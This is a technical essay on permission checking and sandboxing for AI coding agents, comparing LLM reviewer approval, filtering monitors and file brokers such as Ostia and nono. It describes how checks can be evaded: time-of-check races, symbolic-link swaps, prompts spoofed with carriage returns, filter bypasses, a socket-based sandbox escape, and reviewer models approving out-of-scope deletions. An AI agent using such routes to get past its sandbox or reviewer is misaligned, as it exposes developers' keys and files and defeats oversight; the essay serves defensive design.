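An independent test gave much worse results for both products. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The tasks came from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of the user's request unclear. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, while the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

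The reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorized ones. Codex's reviewer blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones (10% versus 7%), but the difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant for any of the products. The percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and the number of out-of-scope actions ranged from 24 in Claude Code to 84 in Codex. The researchers also had Codex review commands inside the sandbox, which it normally wouldn't do.

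The reviewers could hardly have done well, because for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code, and between 20% and 26% for Codex in two runs. False alarms fell to 3% or less. Switching to a stronger model without stating the limits didn't help Codex or Qwen Code.

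Codex still approved some out-of-scope actions because its reviewer weighs risk together with authorization. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A broker with a fixed policy would refuse a forbidden request however harmless it looked.

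Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the researchers reran the complete tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. A developer who writes "delete only my own files in the test environment" helps both the agent and its reviewer.

Even a clear request doesn't show what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and compiles the project again. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. The same command might remove only the build folder in one project, but the source code and its history in another.

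They tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run would also delete or overwrite a file it shouldn't. Without any approval, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. A rule-based checker reduced this only to 69.6%, and Claude Code's auto mode reduced it to 62.7%. The researchers used a different company's model as the reviewer in auto mode, so that figure may not match the product as shipped.

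The paper's own system, Caper, first runs each command in a container with no network access and records which files it changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. A reviewer model then receives a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%. On matching tasks with harmless tools, Caper wrongly blocked 1.0%, while the same reviewer without the report blocked 61.8%, so without that evidence it could reduce harm only by refusing much legitimate work.

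A report like Caper's on `run-tests.sh` could list an attempt to open `test.toml`. The reviewer would then have the path, which a broker gets from the request itself.

### What the companies don't promise

Neither company presents its reviewer as a security boundary. OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases where it approved commands it should have refused. They also don't consider it a defense against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which might submit harmless-looking requests or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

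Anthropic's documentation likewise warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The company considers it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but possibly worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully. For high-stakes changes to production systems, it still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

Some users already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic customer story, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. He normally relies on auto mode, but when a session involves production infrastructure, he turns it off and checks each tool call by hand.

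## Carry out the decision: return a handle or run the command outside

Suppose the developer, a rule or a reviewer model decides that `run-tests.sh` may read `test.toml`. A broker would then return a handle, while Claude Code and Codex would normally run the script again outside the sandbox. The tests can pass either way, but the two approaches differ in what else the script can do and in how sure anyone can be that it opened the right file.

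### Who opens the file after a yes

Garfinkel and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2004 paper on Ostia, a delegating sandbox for Linux. They had already built J2, a filtering sandbox that used the same rule format as Ostia.

When a program in J2 calls `open`, a separate process outside the sandbox, the monitor, decides whether the call may go ahead:

1. A module in the kernel pauses the program and notifies the monitor.
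2. The monitor reads the path and compares it with the policy.
3. The monitor answers yes or no.
4. After a yes, the kernel carries out the program's original call. After a no, the program gets an error.

In Ostia, the program's own call never goes ahead:

1. The kernel module blocks the call and diverts it to a small library inside the program.
2. The library sends the request over a socket to a broker, which the paper calls an agent.
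3. The broker compares the request with the policy.
4. If the policy allows it, the broker opens the file with its own system call and sends back the descriptor.

Some actions don't produce a descriptor, such as renaming a file. For these, the broker does the work and returns only the result.

By these definitions, per-command approval is a filtering design, because the harness allows the command and the command then performs the operation itself. But J2's monitor allows one system call at a time, while a harness allows a whole program at once, including every system call it will make.

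### How an approved request can open a different file

A filtering monitor is vulnerable to a time-of-check race because it checks a name before the kernel opens the file. If an attacker changes what the name refers to in between, the program gets a file that nobody approved.

Suppose a monitor lets `run-tests.sh` read `test.toml` but not the SSH keys, and the script starts a hostile program with two threads that share memory. One thread calls `open` with the path of `test.toml`. The monitor approves the path, but while the first thread is still waiting, the other thread overwrites the path in the program's memory with that of an SSH key. The kernel then reads the new path and opens the key.

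The attacker can also change the file system instead of the path. The script can write to the project folder, so it could create a symbolic link, `~/shop/settings`, that points to `test.toml`. The monitor follows the link, finds an allowed file and approves the request. Before the kernel follows the link, another process replaces it with one that points to the key.

Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* describes both races, along with others found while building J2. It isn't enough for the monitor to work out where a path really leads and check that location, because an attacker with the right permissions can replace any folder in the new path with a link after the check. J2 copies the path into kernel memory before the monitor reads it, which prevents the two-thread attack, but the code for this makes up about a quarter of the kernel module. J2 still can't safely run multithreaded programs,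 because threads also share things like their current folder. It also doesn't prevent the symbolic link attack.

Seccomp user notification, the newer alternative to SIGSYS on Linux, can have the same problem. The kernel pauses a call and notifies a process called the supervisor, which can reply that the call should continue, as J2's monitor would. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that an attacker could rewrite the call's arguments during the pause. A supervisor should therefore send this reply only if some other mechanism would still block an unsafe call.

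With per-command approval, the gap lasts as long as the reviewer takes to answer. During that time, a process left running by an earlier sandboxed command could rewrite `run-tests.sh`, since sandboxed commands can write to the project folder. Even if the developer read the script before approving it, the harness will run the new version outside the sandbox unless it compares the script with the version the developer saw.

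There is little research on these races in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by main subject and found two on time-of-check races. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), looked at agents that check something with one tool call and act on it with the next. In a simulated workplace chat system, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Combining the calls into a single tool reduced the gap to 0.07 seconds, mostly because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

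### How a broker can be sure which file it opened

A broker prevents the two-thread attack because it works from its own copy of the request. After the message arrives, changes the target makes to its own memory can't affect the path that the broker checks and then opens.

Garfinkel and colleagues add that delegation alone doesn't prevent every race. The file system is still shared, so a broker that checks `~/shop/settings` and then opens it by name is as vulnerable to a swapped link as J2 is. Chromium's Linux broker has this weakness if an untrusted program can create links inside a folder on the broker's list.

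A broker has an advantage over a filtering monitor because it chooses how to open the file. The monitor has to accept the call the program made, and most programs don't guard against races. A broker can take the path one folder at a time, moving into each folder and examining any link before following it. Garfinkel explains that this is safe because no other process can change the broker's current folder between a check and the next step.

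Newer versions of Linux do more of this work in the kernel. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* describes options that let a trusted program restrict how the kernel follows an untrusted path. According to LWN, a news site about Linux development, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` blocks links anywhere in the path, while the older `O_NOFOLLOW` checks only the last part. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` keeps the search inside a chosen folder. A broker can therefore check the path, then open the file with a call that fails if an attacker has inserted a link.

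Seccomp user notification supports this design too. The supervisor can open the file itself and place the descriptor in the target's table instead of telling the kernel to continue the call. It has to read the path from the target's memory, confirm that the call is still waiting, and then use only its own copy of the path. What `run-tests.sh` needs is very close to the intended use described in the manual page, in which a privileged process helps a less privileged one get past kernel-enforced restrictions when the supervisor considers this safe.

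A filtering design can also close these gaps, with more help from the kernel. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) presents Systrace, a filtering sandbox that resolves every link in a path before checking it. The kernel keeps the checked path in its own memory, uses that path to carry out the call, and refuses to follow any links. If an attacker swaps in a link after the check, the call fails instead of opening the wrong file. This seems to answer Garfinkel's objection to resolving paths in advance, although Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a year later that they knew of no filtering sandbox that had solved the problem.

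### What delegation cost in Ostia

Garfinkel and colleagues measured both of their sandboxes on the same laptop. Times for a single call are in microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Measurement | No sandbox | J2 (filtering) | Ostia (delegating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One `open` call | 3.92 µs | 20.42 µs | 31.16 µs |
| Serving 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s (0.2% slower) | 10.90 s (0.5% slower) |
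| Building a small program | 8.12 s | 8.78 s (8.1% slower) | 10.11 s (24.5% slower) |
| Lines of C code in the kernel module | None | 1,400 | 200 |

An `open` call took about eight times as long in Ostia as it did without a sandbox. This hardly slowed the web server, because both sandboxes let a program read from an open file without another check. The build unpacked, configured and compiled gzip, a compression tool with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. It slowed down much more than the server because it made many restricted calls and did little computing between them.

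The paper treats the build as a worst case and considers the slowdown tolerable, partly because people don't often build untrusted software. Coding agents routinely build and test software, some of which may be untrusted, so the 24.5% slowdown is the most relevant result in the table for them. The absolute times come from a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 and an early version of Ostia, so we can't infer much from them about a modern broker on a modern computer.

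Ostia also sends every `open` to its broker, which a coding agent's sandbox might not need to do. The shop profile already lets commands read the project and the system files that common tools use. If the broker received only the calls that the sandbox had refused, as Chromium's does on Windows, it would get one request for `test.toml` and perhaps a few others. This is harder on Linux, where a seccomp filter can't read the path and would have to stop every `open` to catch the one for `test.toml`.

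Per-command approval also adds time, because the script has to start again. Suppose the tests run for two minutes before they fail. Repeating those two minutes adds as much time as Ostia would over more than four million `open` calls, not counting the wait for someone to answer the prompt.

The difference in kernel code matters because a kernel bug can expose the whole computer, while a bug in the monitor or broker usually defeats only the sandbox. Ostia's kernel module took a few days to write, and J2's took many weeks. Outside the kernel, Ostia's broker and J2's monitor were about the same size, at 3,200 and 3,000 lines. Ostia also needed 1,000 lines for the library inside the target, but the sandbox's security doesn't depend on that code, just as Chromium's doesn't depend on its interceptions.

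### One settings file, handled both ways

Suppose the developer's home folder contains 40,000 files and the tests take ten minutes (both figures are invented). `run-tests.sh` needs to read only one of those files, which takes a fraction of a second. If the developer approves running the script outside the sandbox, it can read and change nearly all 40,000 files and contact any server for the full ten minutes.

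With a broker, the script stays in the sandbox and gets only the read-only handle.

| | Script approved to run outside | Broker returns a handle |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everything the developer can read, change or contact | Reading `test.toml` |
| Duration | Until the script and everything it started have exited | Until every process with the handle has closed it or exited |
| Child processes | They also get the developer's access | They may inherit the handle but stay in the sandbox |
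| What the log can record | The command, the reason and the decision | Each path requested, the type of access and the decision |
| What the developer can take back | The access, by stopping every process that has it | Future requests at any time; the handle, by stopping every process that has it |

Child processes can extend an approval beyond the script. If `run-tests.sh` starts a program in the background and then exits, that program may keep running with the developer's access after the agent has reported that the tests passed. In Ostia, when a confined process creates a child, the broker creates a second broker for the child, so the child's requests go through the same checks and it can't open anything directly.

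The logs would differ too. After the approved run, the harness could record that it ran `./run-tests.sh` outside the sandbox and that the script exited normally. A broker's log might contain these lines, which are invented for illustration:

```
14:02:07  run-tests.sh  read  ~/.config/shop/test.toml   allowed
14:02:09  run-tests.sh  read  ~/.ssh/id_ed25519          refused
```

The second line would be an obvious reason to investigate. If the script had run outside the sandbox, it could have read the key without leaving a trace in the harness's log.

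A detailed log is useful only if somebody reads it. Provos reports that one service provider's use of Systrace produced about 350,000 entries for 142 users in two months, roughly 40 per user per day, even though it mostly recorded refused calls, program starts and network connections. Counting each user's violations helped the operators pick out unusual behavior. A broker's log also doesn't show what the script did with the handle, such as how much of `test.toml` it read or how it used the contents.

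### Taking access back

A file descriptor is hard to take back because a later policy change doesn't affect files that are already open. The broker can refuse the next request, but to end access to `test.toml`, the developer has to stop the script and any child process that inherited the descriptor.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with permissions that outlast the reason for granting them. It presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting in one source file and then carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file only. When the agent requests the second, PORTICO checks a set of rules written for the task and issues a temporary handle, which it cancels when the relevant tests pass.

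PORTICO can do this because its handles are references, not file descriptors. The monitor looks up the reference each time the model calls a tool, so a canceled one stops working immediately. In ten test cases where the agent tried to use a permission after its purpose had ended, PORTICO refused all ten. A version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never canceled them allowed all ten. The test shows that cancellation works, but it doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

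PORTICO records the reason for each decision along with the action and its target. It relies on trusted events, such as a test run that the monitor started, to determine whether a step is finished, rather than on the model's report.

This wouldn't help much once `run-tests.sh` was running, because PORTICO checks tool calls, and the script's own `open` calls happen inside a single tool call. A call already in progress can also finish after its permission ends, unless the system checks again just before the action. To make a file handle equally easy to cancel, a broker would have to perform every read itself. Ostia avoids that for speed, so its handles can't be canceled.

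### What a handle doesn't solve

A broker that asks the user about each file could ask far more often than a harness that asks about each command. Users already approve nearly every prompt, and more prompts could make this worse. Most of these prompts can be replaced with rules, because programs tend to open the same files on every run. Systrace can record what a program does during a training run, turn the record into rules, and ask the user only about calls the rules don't cover. This assumes the program isn't malicious during the training run.

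*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that works in a similar way. When a command tries to read something sensitive, YoloFS pauses the access and prompts the user with a question such as "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with their usual safeguards, and users had to respond less often. But YoloFS also holds back all file changes until the user reviews them together, so it rarely has to prompt before a write. The result shows that prompting for individual paths can be practical, but it doesn't show that a broker without such a review would produce fewer prompts.

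Another problem is that if `test.toml` contains a database password, a read-only handle lets the script read it. The sandbox may stop the script from sending the password anywhere, but the script could write it to a file in the project, and a later command with network access could send it. Garfinkel describes a similar leak between two confined programs, one that can read private data and one that can use the network. If the sandbox lets them communicate, the first can pass the data to the second, which can send it out.

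Because a broker opens the file itself, it can sometimes return something safer than the file the target requested. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest giving a program its own version of the system's password file, or a network connection that already has a filter attached. For the shop project, the broker could return a copy of `test.toml`, prepared in advance by somebody, with a password that works only for a test database. A command approved to run outside the sandbox would open the real file instead.

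A path also doesn't show why a program is requesting a file. A legitimate test and a theft would both request to read `test.toml`. A request to run a command can be more informative, because it comes with the model's reason and the harness has the user's instructions. A broker for a coding agent could show the reviewer both the path and the purpose, for example that `run-tests.sh`, which the agent started to check its repair, is requesting to read `~/.config/shop/test.toml`. Chromium's low-level broker has no conversation to use, and it doesn't need one because its developers decided in advance which files each process should have.

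### Which advantages need a broker

Codex can also run an approved command in a wider sandbox that adds only one permission, such as reading `test.toml`, instead of giving it the developer's full access. The log can then record that permission. The kernel enforces the limit as part of each `open` call, so there is no separate monitor for the command to race against.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from narrowing the request, and several systems do this without a broker. Systrace can give a program extra privilege for one system call and remove it immediately after. This lets `ping`, a tool for testing network connections, make the one privileged call it needs without running entirely as the administrator. YoloFS checks individual paths inside the kernel. As with a broker, the reviewer can judge a specific action, and the program can't use the rest of the user's access.

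Systrace, YoloFS and brokers also catch the request while the program is running, so they get the exact path and the program can continue from where it stopped. With Codex's wider sandbox, the model normally has to work out the path and rerun the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this partly to the tools used to build sandboxes. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process limit its own access, can add restrictions to a running process but can't remove them. When a command starts, Bubblewrap fixes the set of files the command can see.

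A broker adds three things of its own:

- **It can make sure that the file it checked is the file the target gets.** The same process does both, and it can open the file in a way that resists changed links. Systrace needs extra kernel code to achieve this, and a supervisor that only tells Linux to continue can't achieve it at all.
- **The target gets the result without getting permission to open anything.** If another program later puts a different file at the same path, the script's handle still refers to the original. With a wider sandbox, the script may be able to open the path again and get whatever is there.
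- **The broker can change what it returns.** It can provide a copy, remove write access or set up a connection in a particular way, and the target doesn't need to cooperate.

Per-command approval works better when a few handles aren't enough to do the work. Even in Ostia, the broker couldn't start a new program on the target's behalf, because `execve` replaces the code of the process that calls it, so Garfinkel and colleagues had to add a special call to the kernel. The broker also had to track each target's current folder and user identity so that paths and permissions would work as usual. A harness that runs `docker` outside the sandbox needs none of this, and the user can approve the whole task with one answer.

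For `run-tests.sh`, replacing full access with permission to read one file removes most of the danger, whether or not a broker opens the file. With a broker, the main benefit would be that the model wouldn't have to guess the path and the developer wouldn't have to run the tests twice. A broker would matter more if the file were in a folder that untrusted programs could change, or if the script should receive an edited copy.

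## Build a broker for programs that were not written for one

Neither `run-tests.sh` nor the test runner it starts contains code for requesting a file from a broker. Chromium's Linux sandbox solves this problem for graphics drivers by installing a signal handler in the target. But a handler disappears whenever a process loads a new program, and a shell command may load dozens. So a broker for coding agents has to intercept system calls without putting code inside the target.

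nono, an open-source sandbox for AI agents, can do this on Linux. Its maker is nolabs, whose co-founder Luke Hinds earlier built the software-signing project Sigstore, according to Help Net Security's *Nono*. A developer starts the whole agent through nono, for example with `nono run --profile nolabs-ai/opencode -- opencode` for an agent named OpenCode. The project's introduction, nolabs' *nono*, explains that the agent can then read and write the current folder but can't reach the SSH keys or the developer's other files. The harness is inside the sandbox too, but an unsandboxed parent process, the supervisor, stays outside and can act as a broker.

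The broker in nono 0.64.1 is off by default, and without it the sandbox refuses anything outside its profile. Suppose the developer of the shop project has turned it on by enabling the capability elevation setting.

### A fixed floor and a filter above it

The lower layer is Landlock, the Linux feature that lets a process limit its own access. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the file rules as lists of actions that a process may perform on a folder and everything below it. Every program the process later starts inherits the limits, and no program can remove them. For the shop project, the rules would allow reading and writing `~/shop` and reading the system files that tools need, but none would grant access to `~/.config`.

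The upper layer is a five-instruction seccomp filter. In nono 0.57.0, it sends the system calls `openat` and `openat2` to the supervisor and lets all others continue to Landlock. `openat` is a version of `open` that can look up a path starting from a chosen folder. On current Linux systems, the standard C library uses `openat` when a program calls `open`.

Because the filter can't read paths, it sends the supervisor every such call from every program, including calls for files in the project. Ostia worked the same way and slowed a small build by 24.5%. While this filter is active, each file open waits for another process to reply, so file opens can't literally have the "zero latency" that nolabs advertises for nono.

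### One request from the test runner

Here is what happens when the test runner opens `test.toml`:

1. **Before the agent starts, nono prepares the child process.** The child installs the filter, and the kernel returns a special descriptor for receiving notifications. The child passes this descriptor to the supervisor over a Unix socket, then applies the Landlock rules to itself and loads the agent.
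2. **The test runner calls `openat`.** The kernel runs the filter, pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor. The notification contains the thread's number, the call's arguments and a unique ID.
3. **The supervisor reads the path.** The argument is only an address, but the supervisor can read the target's memory through a file that Linux provides for each process. If the path is relative, the supervisor works out which folder it starts from. Chromium's broker refuses calls that start from an open directory, but nono has to support them because ordinary tools make them.
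4. **The supervisor checks the ID.** The test runner might have exited, and Linux might have given its number to another process. If the ID is no longer valid, the supervisor drops the request.
5. **An approval backend decides.** This is a replaceable piece of code that receives the path, the type of access, an optional reason and the number of the requesting process.
6. **The supervisor opens the file.** It isn't under the Landlock rules, so the kernel applies the developer's ordinary permissions.
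7. **The kernel places a copy of the descriptor in the test runner's table.** In the same operation, it returns the descriptor's number as the result of `openat`. The test runner then reads its settings.

If the backend refuses, the test runner gets an error, as it would from any failed `openat`. Step 7 requires Linux 5.14 or later.

The injected descriptor closes when the process starts another program. A helper that needs `test.toml` must therefore make its own request, which the same filter catches. This keeps access from spreading to other programs, but it could break a program that opens a file for a child process to inherit.

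### Who answers the request

By default, the developer answers in the terminal. With an invented user name, the main part of the prompt in nono 0.63.0 would look like this:

```
[nono]   Path:   /home/dana/.config/shop/test.toml
[nono]   Access: read-only
[nono] Grant access? [y/N]
```

This is a much easier question than whether to run `./run-tests.sh` outside the sandbox. But the prompt doesn't show which program made the request, even though the supervisor has its process number, so the developer can't tell whether the test runner or a malicious package requested the file.

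The text in the prompt comes partly from the target, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. One of nono's tests uses a path that contains `/etc/shadow`, a carriage return and then `/tmp/harmless`. On an ordinary terminal, the second part would print over the first, and the user would approve the wrong file. nono replaces the carriage return with a space, so both parts stay visible. It also reads the answer directly from the terminal instead of standard input, which belongs to the sandboxed program. It refuses the request if there is no terminal.

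A comment in nono's library lists two other backends, one that approves paths matching a pattern and one that sends the request to an external service and waits. The module list in nono 0.64.1 has an entry for the terminal prompt but no obvious one for the external service, so developers may have to write that backend themselves. A backend needs only two functions, one that decides on the request and one that returns the backend's name.

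Such a backend could pass the request and the user's instructions to a reviewer model, which would then have both the exact path and the purpose of the task. The harness would have to supply the conversation through a trusted channel, because a harness inside the sandbox may be under an attacker's control.

A backend can return "timeout" as well as "granted" or "denied", and the library's tests confirm that a timeout counts as neither. The supervisor must therefore open a file only after an explicit grant, because code that checked only for a denial would also open the file after a timeout.

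### Why Landlock doesn't stop the script from reading the file

The filter stopped the test runner's call before it reached Landlock, and the call never ran. Landlock's rules would have made the kernel refuse that call, but they didn't apply to the separate call that the supervisor made.

Like ordinary file permissions, Landlock's read and write permissions apply only when a process opens a file. Salaün adds that a descriptor keeps its Landlock properties when one process passes it to another. The test runner can therefore use a descriptor it receives to read a file that it couldn't open itself.

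According to the introduction to nono 0.74.0, no function can expand a sandbox's permissions once they are in force. This is still true of the Landlock rules when the broker is on. After the approval, the test runner can read this one open file, but Landlock would still refuse a direct call to open `test.toml` again.

### Two ways to say yes

Instead of opening the file itself, the supervisor can tell the kernel to continue the original call. CS50's *seccomp_unotify*, a copy of the Linux manual page from Harvard's introductory computing course, covers both replies.

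| Supervisor's reply | What happens to the original call | Does Landlock check the target's call? | What if the target changes the path during the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a descriptor | It never runs | No | The target still gets the file the supervisor opened |
| Continue | The kernel runs it | Yes | The kernel uses the new path |
| Return an error | It never runs | No | The target gets nothing |

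Replying "continue" brings back the time-of-check race, because the kernel reads the path again from the target's memory. It is safe only if another protection would still block a changed call.

In nono's design, Landlock can be that other protection. If the test runner opens a source file in `~/shop`, the supervisor could safely reply "continue", because Landlock would block an attacker who changed the path to an SSH key. For `test.toml`, "continue" wouldn't work, because Landlock would refuse the original call. To make it work, the designer would have to loosen the Landlock rules to cover every file the supervisor might approve, which would make the race exploitable again.

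So the supervisor can continue calls that the floor already allows and inject descriptors for exceptions. This works well for adding access but not for removing it. Suppose the developer wants to protect a password file, `~/shop/.env`, but leave the rest of the project open. Landlock has no rule for denying one file inside an allowed folder. If the supervisor refused requests for `.env`, it would stop little more than honest programs. A hostile program could request `README.md`, wait for "continue" and swap the path. It could also use the older `open` system call, which nono's filter doesn't catch on ordinary PCs.

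Landlock also limits the damage if a target gets around the filter in other ways. According to the manual, a target may be able to bypass notifications by installing another filter whose result takes priority. The target still wouldn't gain access to any file outside the Landlock rules.

### A system call that waits for a person

An ordinary file open takes microseconds, while a developer may take half a minute to answer a prompt. The calling thread is paused the whole time, but clocks keep running, so a test with a five-second limit may fail even though the developer approves the file.

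The wait also gives signals more time to interrupt the call. A signal can make the test runner abandon its `openat`, return from the calling function and reuse the memory that held the path. If the supervisor read that memory afterward, it would get arbitrary bytes and might try to use them as a file path. CS50's copy of the manual therefore requires the supervisor to check the notification's ID after reading the target's memory and before using what it read.

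When a signal interrupts a call, the kernel sometimes restarts it. This produces a second notification for the same request, so the developer could have to answer the same prompt twice. Go programs are especially likely to cause this because Go's runtime sends signals to its own threads. On kernel 5.19 or later, nono turns on an option that lets only fatal signals interrupt the call once the supervisor has received it.

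A long wait also gives another program more time to swap a folder or symbolic link. To guard against this, a supervisor could locate the file before asking and keep a reference to it using the Linux option `O_PATH`, which doesn't open the file's contents. The supervisor would show the developer the file's real location and, if the developer approves, open the file through that reference.

If the supervisor crashes, later notified calls fail with the error "Function not implemented". In nono's design, almost every attempt to open a file would then fail, so the agent would soon stop working, but no program would escape the sandbox as a result.

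### What a file broker doesn't cover

Builds do much more than open files. The table shows how the two layers treat other actions when a program needs an exception.

| Action | With only the two layers | What an exception needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program outside the allowed folders | Landlock refuses | A broker that starts the program in a sandbox of its own |
| Rename or delete a file outside the project | Landlock refuses | A supervisor that performs the action and returns the result |
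| Connect to a server | Landlock can restrict the port but not the host | A proxy that checks the host |
| Connect to a local service | Depends on the Landlock version and settings | A list of allowed sockets, and a service that is safe to expose |
| Change a file's permissions or owner | Landlock can't restrict it | A filter that blocks the call or sends it to a supervisor |

**Starting programs.** The supervisor can't answer `execve` with a descriptor, because the call is supposed to replace the program that made it. nono has a separate feature for starting programs. According to nolabs, when the agent calls a tool such as `git`, a broker starts it in its own sandbox, with its own rules for files, network access and credentials. The tool doesn't inherit the agent's access.

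In nolabs' example, the agent may run GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, only to list or view issues. Another rule could let `git` start `ssh` but stop the agent from running `ssh` directly. This resembles the escalation in Codex that gives a program a new sandbox, except that the developer writes the tool's policy in advance.

Such a broker works best for tools the agent can't change. The developer could write a policy that lets `run-tests.sh` read `test.toml`, but the agent can rewrite the script, so the policy would in effect let the agent read the file. That may be acceptable for test settings, but not for an SSH key.

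**Renaming and deleting.** Many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it over the original, so that a crash can't leave a half-written file. If a tool tried to update `test.toml` this way, the update would fail at the rename even if the developer had approved creating the copy.

To fix this, the filter would have to send renames to the supervisor too, as the manual's example program does with folder creation. When the target in that program tries to create a folder under `/tmp`, the supervisor creates it and sends back a success value. A rename is harder to handle safely because it involves two paths, and an attacker could change a link in either one.

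**Network connections.** Landlock has been able to restrict TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, since version 4 of its interface. It could not restrict UDP, which many name lookups use, until version 10, so a sandbox that relies on Landlock alone leaves UDP open on older systems. Rules for both protocols specify only a port number, so allowing port 443, which secure websites use, allows connections to all of them.

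A sandbox can get around this by allowing connections only to a proxy like Claude Code's. If the kernel is too old for Landlock's TCP rules, nono can send connection attempts to the supervisor instead. The address is in the target's memory, so replying "continue" creates the same race as with a path. The supervisor could avoid the race by making the connection itself and replacing the target's socket with the connected one, which the kernel allows. It would then have to copy any options the target had set on the original socket.

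**Local services.** Like Docker, some other local services can act with the developer's full access for any program that reaches their Unix sockets. Before version 0.55.0, nono let sandboxed programs reach such sockets. *CVE-2026-47128 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, calls the resulting escape easy. Landlock can now restrict connections to services outside the sandbox, whether their sockets have a path or only an abstract name. nono can also check socket paths against a list, but this check is off by default in version 0.64.1.

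**File metadata.** Landlock can't restrict `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, or `stat`, which returns details such as size. With only nono's two layers, a hostile script could make the SSH keys readable by other users of the computer, though it couldn't read them itself. Access to `stat` does help a broker, because many scripts check that a file exists before they open it, and under Landlock this check succeeds. In a sandbox that hides the file, the script might stop at the check and never make a request.

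### What macOS users get instead

nono's command-line program turns on the file broker only in Linux builds. On macOS, nono uses Apple's Seatbelt, and the test runner's call to open `test.toml` fails. The limits last for the life of the process, so the developer has to add the path to the profile and restart the agent. Every program in the new session can then read the file.

A program written for nono could request a path over the supervisor's socket, and the library includes code for identifying the caller on macOS. But existing test runners and compilers were not written to use the socket.

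Apple's Endpoint Security framework can pause a file open while another program decides whether to allow it. The framework can't return a file descriptor from that program, and Seatbelt can still block an open that the program allows. A designer would therefore have to loosen the Seatbelt profile and rely on the framework for the finer decisions, which makes this a filtering design. The deciding program also needs special permission from Apple.

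Windows users can run nono in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Hinds told Help Net Security that Landlock works there exactly as it does on ordinary Linux. The broker doesn't work in WSL2 because the kernel returns an error when nono tries to set up notifications. When this happens, nono prints a message and turns off capability elevation, leaving only the fixed limits.

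### Let tools use a credential without holding it

A broker can provide the use of a credential much as it provides an open file. nono does this with a proxy outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's web version does for Git. The tool holds only a "phantom" credential, and the proxy gets the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain. nono can also restrict what the tool can do with the credential. In nolabs' example, the proxy lets `gh` read one project's issues but refuses every other request to GitHub. To apply such specific restrictions to an encrypted connection, the proxy has to decrypt it, so the tool must trust a certificate from the proxy. A hijacked agent could still copy private information from the issues it can read.

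### Choosing when to ask

nono's terminal backend asks one question per request, and a build can open thousands of files. Anyone who builds a broker like this needs to settle most requests without a prompt.

The project and ordinary system files belong in the floor, where the supervisor can let calls continue. Rules can cover other files that a tool reads on every run. For the shop project, a rule would allow reading `test.toml` once the developer has approved it. The rule should name that exact file rather than all of `~/.config`, which often contains login details for other programs. Path matching should also compare whole folder names, as nono's library does, so that a rule for `/home/dana/shop` doesn't cover `/home/dana/shop-private`.

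The broker's rules should deny access to SSH keys and stored passwords without prompting the user. Users approve most prompts, so asking would mainly give an attacker a chance to gain access. If a tool needs one of these secrets, the developer can provide it through a proxy.

Programs also look for many files that don't exist. A test runner might try six locations for its settings and find them in the last. The supervisor can return "no such file" for the first five without a prompt, as long as the program isn't trying to create them. Under Landlock, this reveals nothing the program couldn't have learned from `stat`.

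The remaining cases, unfamiliar files that exist and attempts to write outside the project, are worth asking the developer about. The prompt should name the program and the command that started it. The supervisor should remember the answer, including a refusal, for the rest of the run. Otherwise, a hostile program could repeat its request until the developer gave in.

The remaining questions are hard to group. A program with one thread can't request its second file until it gets an answer about the first, so the supervisor can't show both requests together. It could group requests from parallel jobs, which may all be waiting at once. For a single program, it could use a record of an earlier run and ask, for example, whether the tests may read the same four files as yesterday. The developer would then see all four paths in one prompt, and the tests still couldn't open anything else in those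 folders.

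## Test the broker, because attackers will aim at it

A broker for the shop project can open `test.toml` for `run-tests.sh`, but it can also open the SSH keys. It reads requests from programs that may be hostile, so a mistake in its code could give a target the access that the sandbox removed. Without a broker, a hostile script would have to find a gap in the sandbox's rules or a bug in the kernel to escape.

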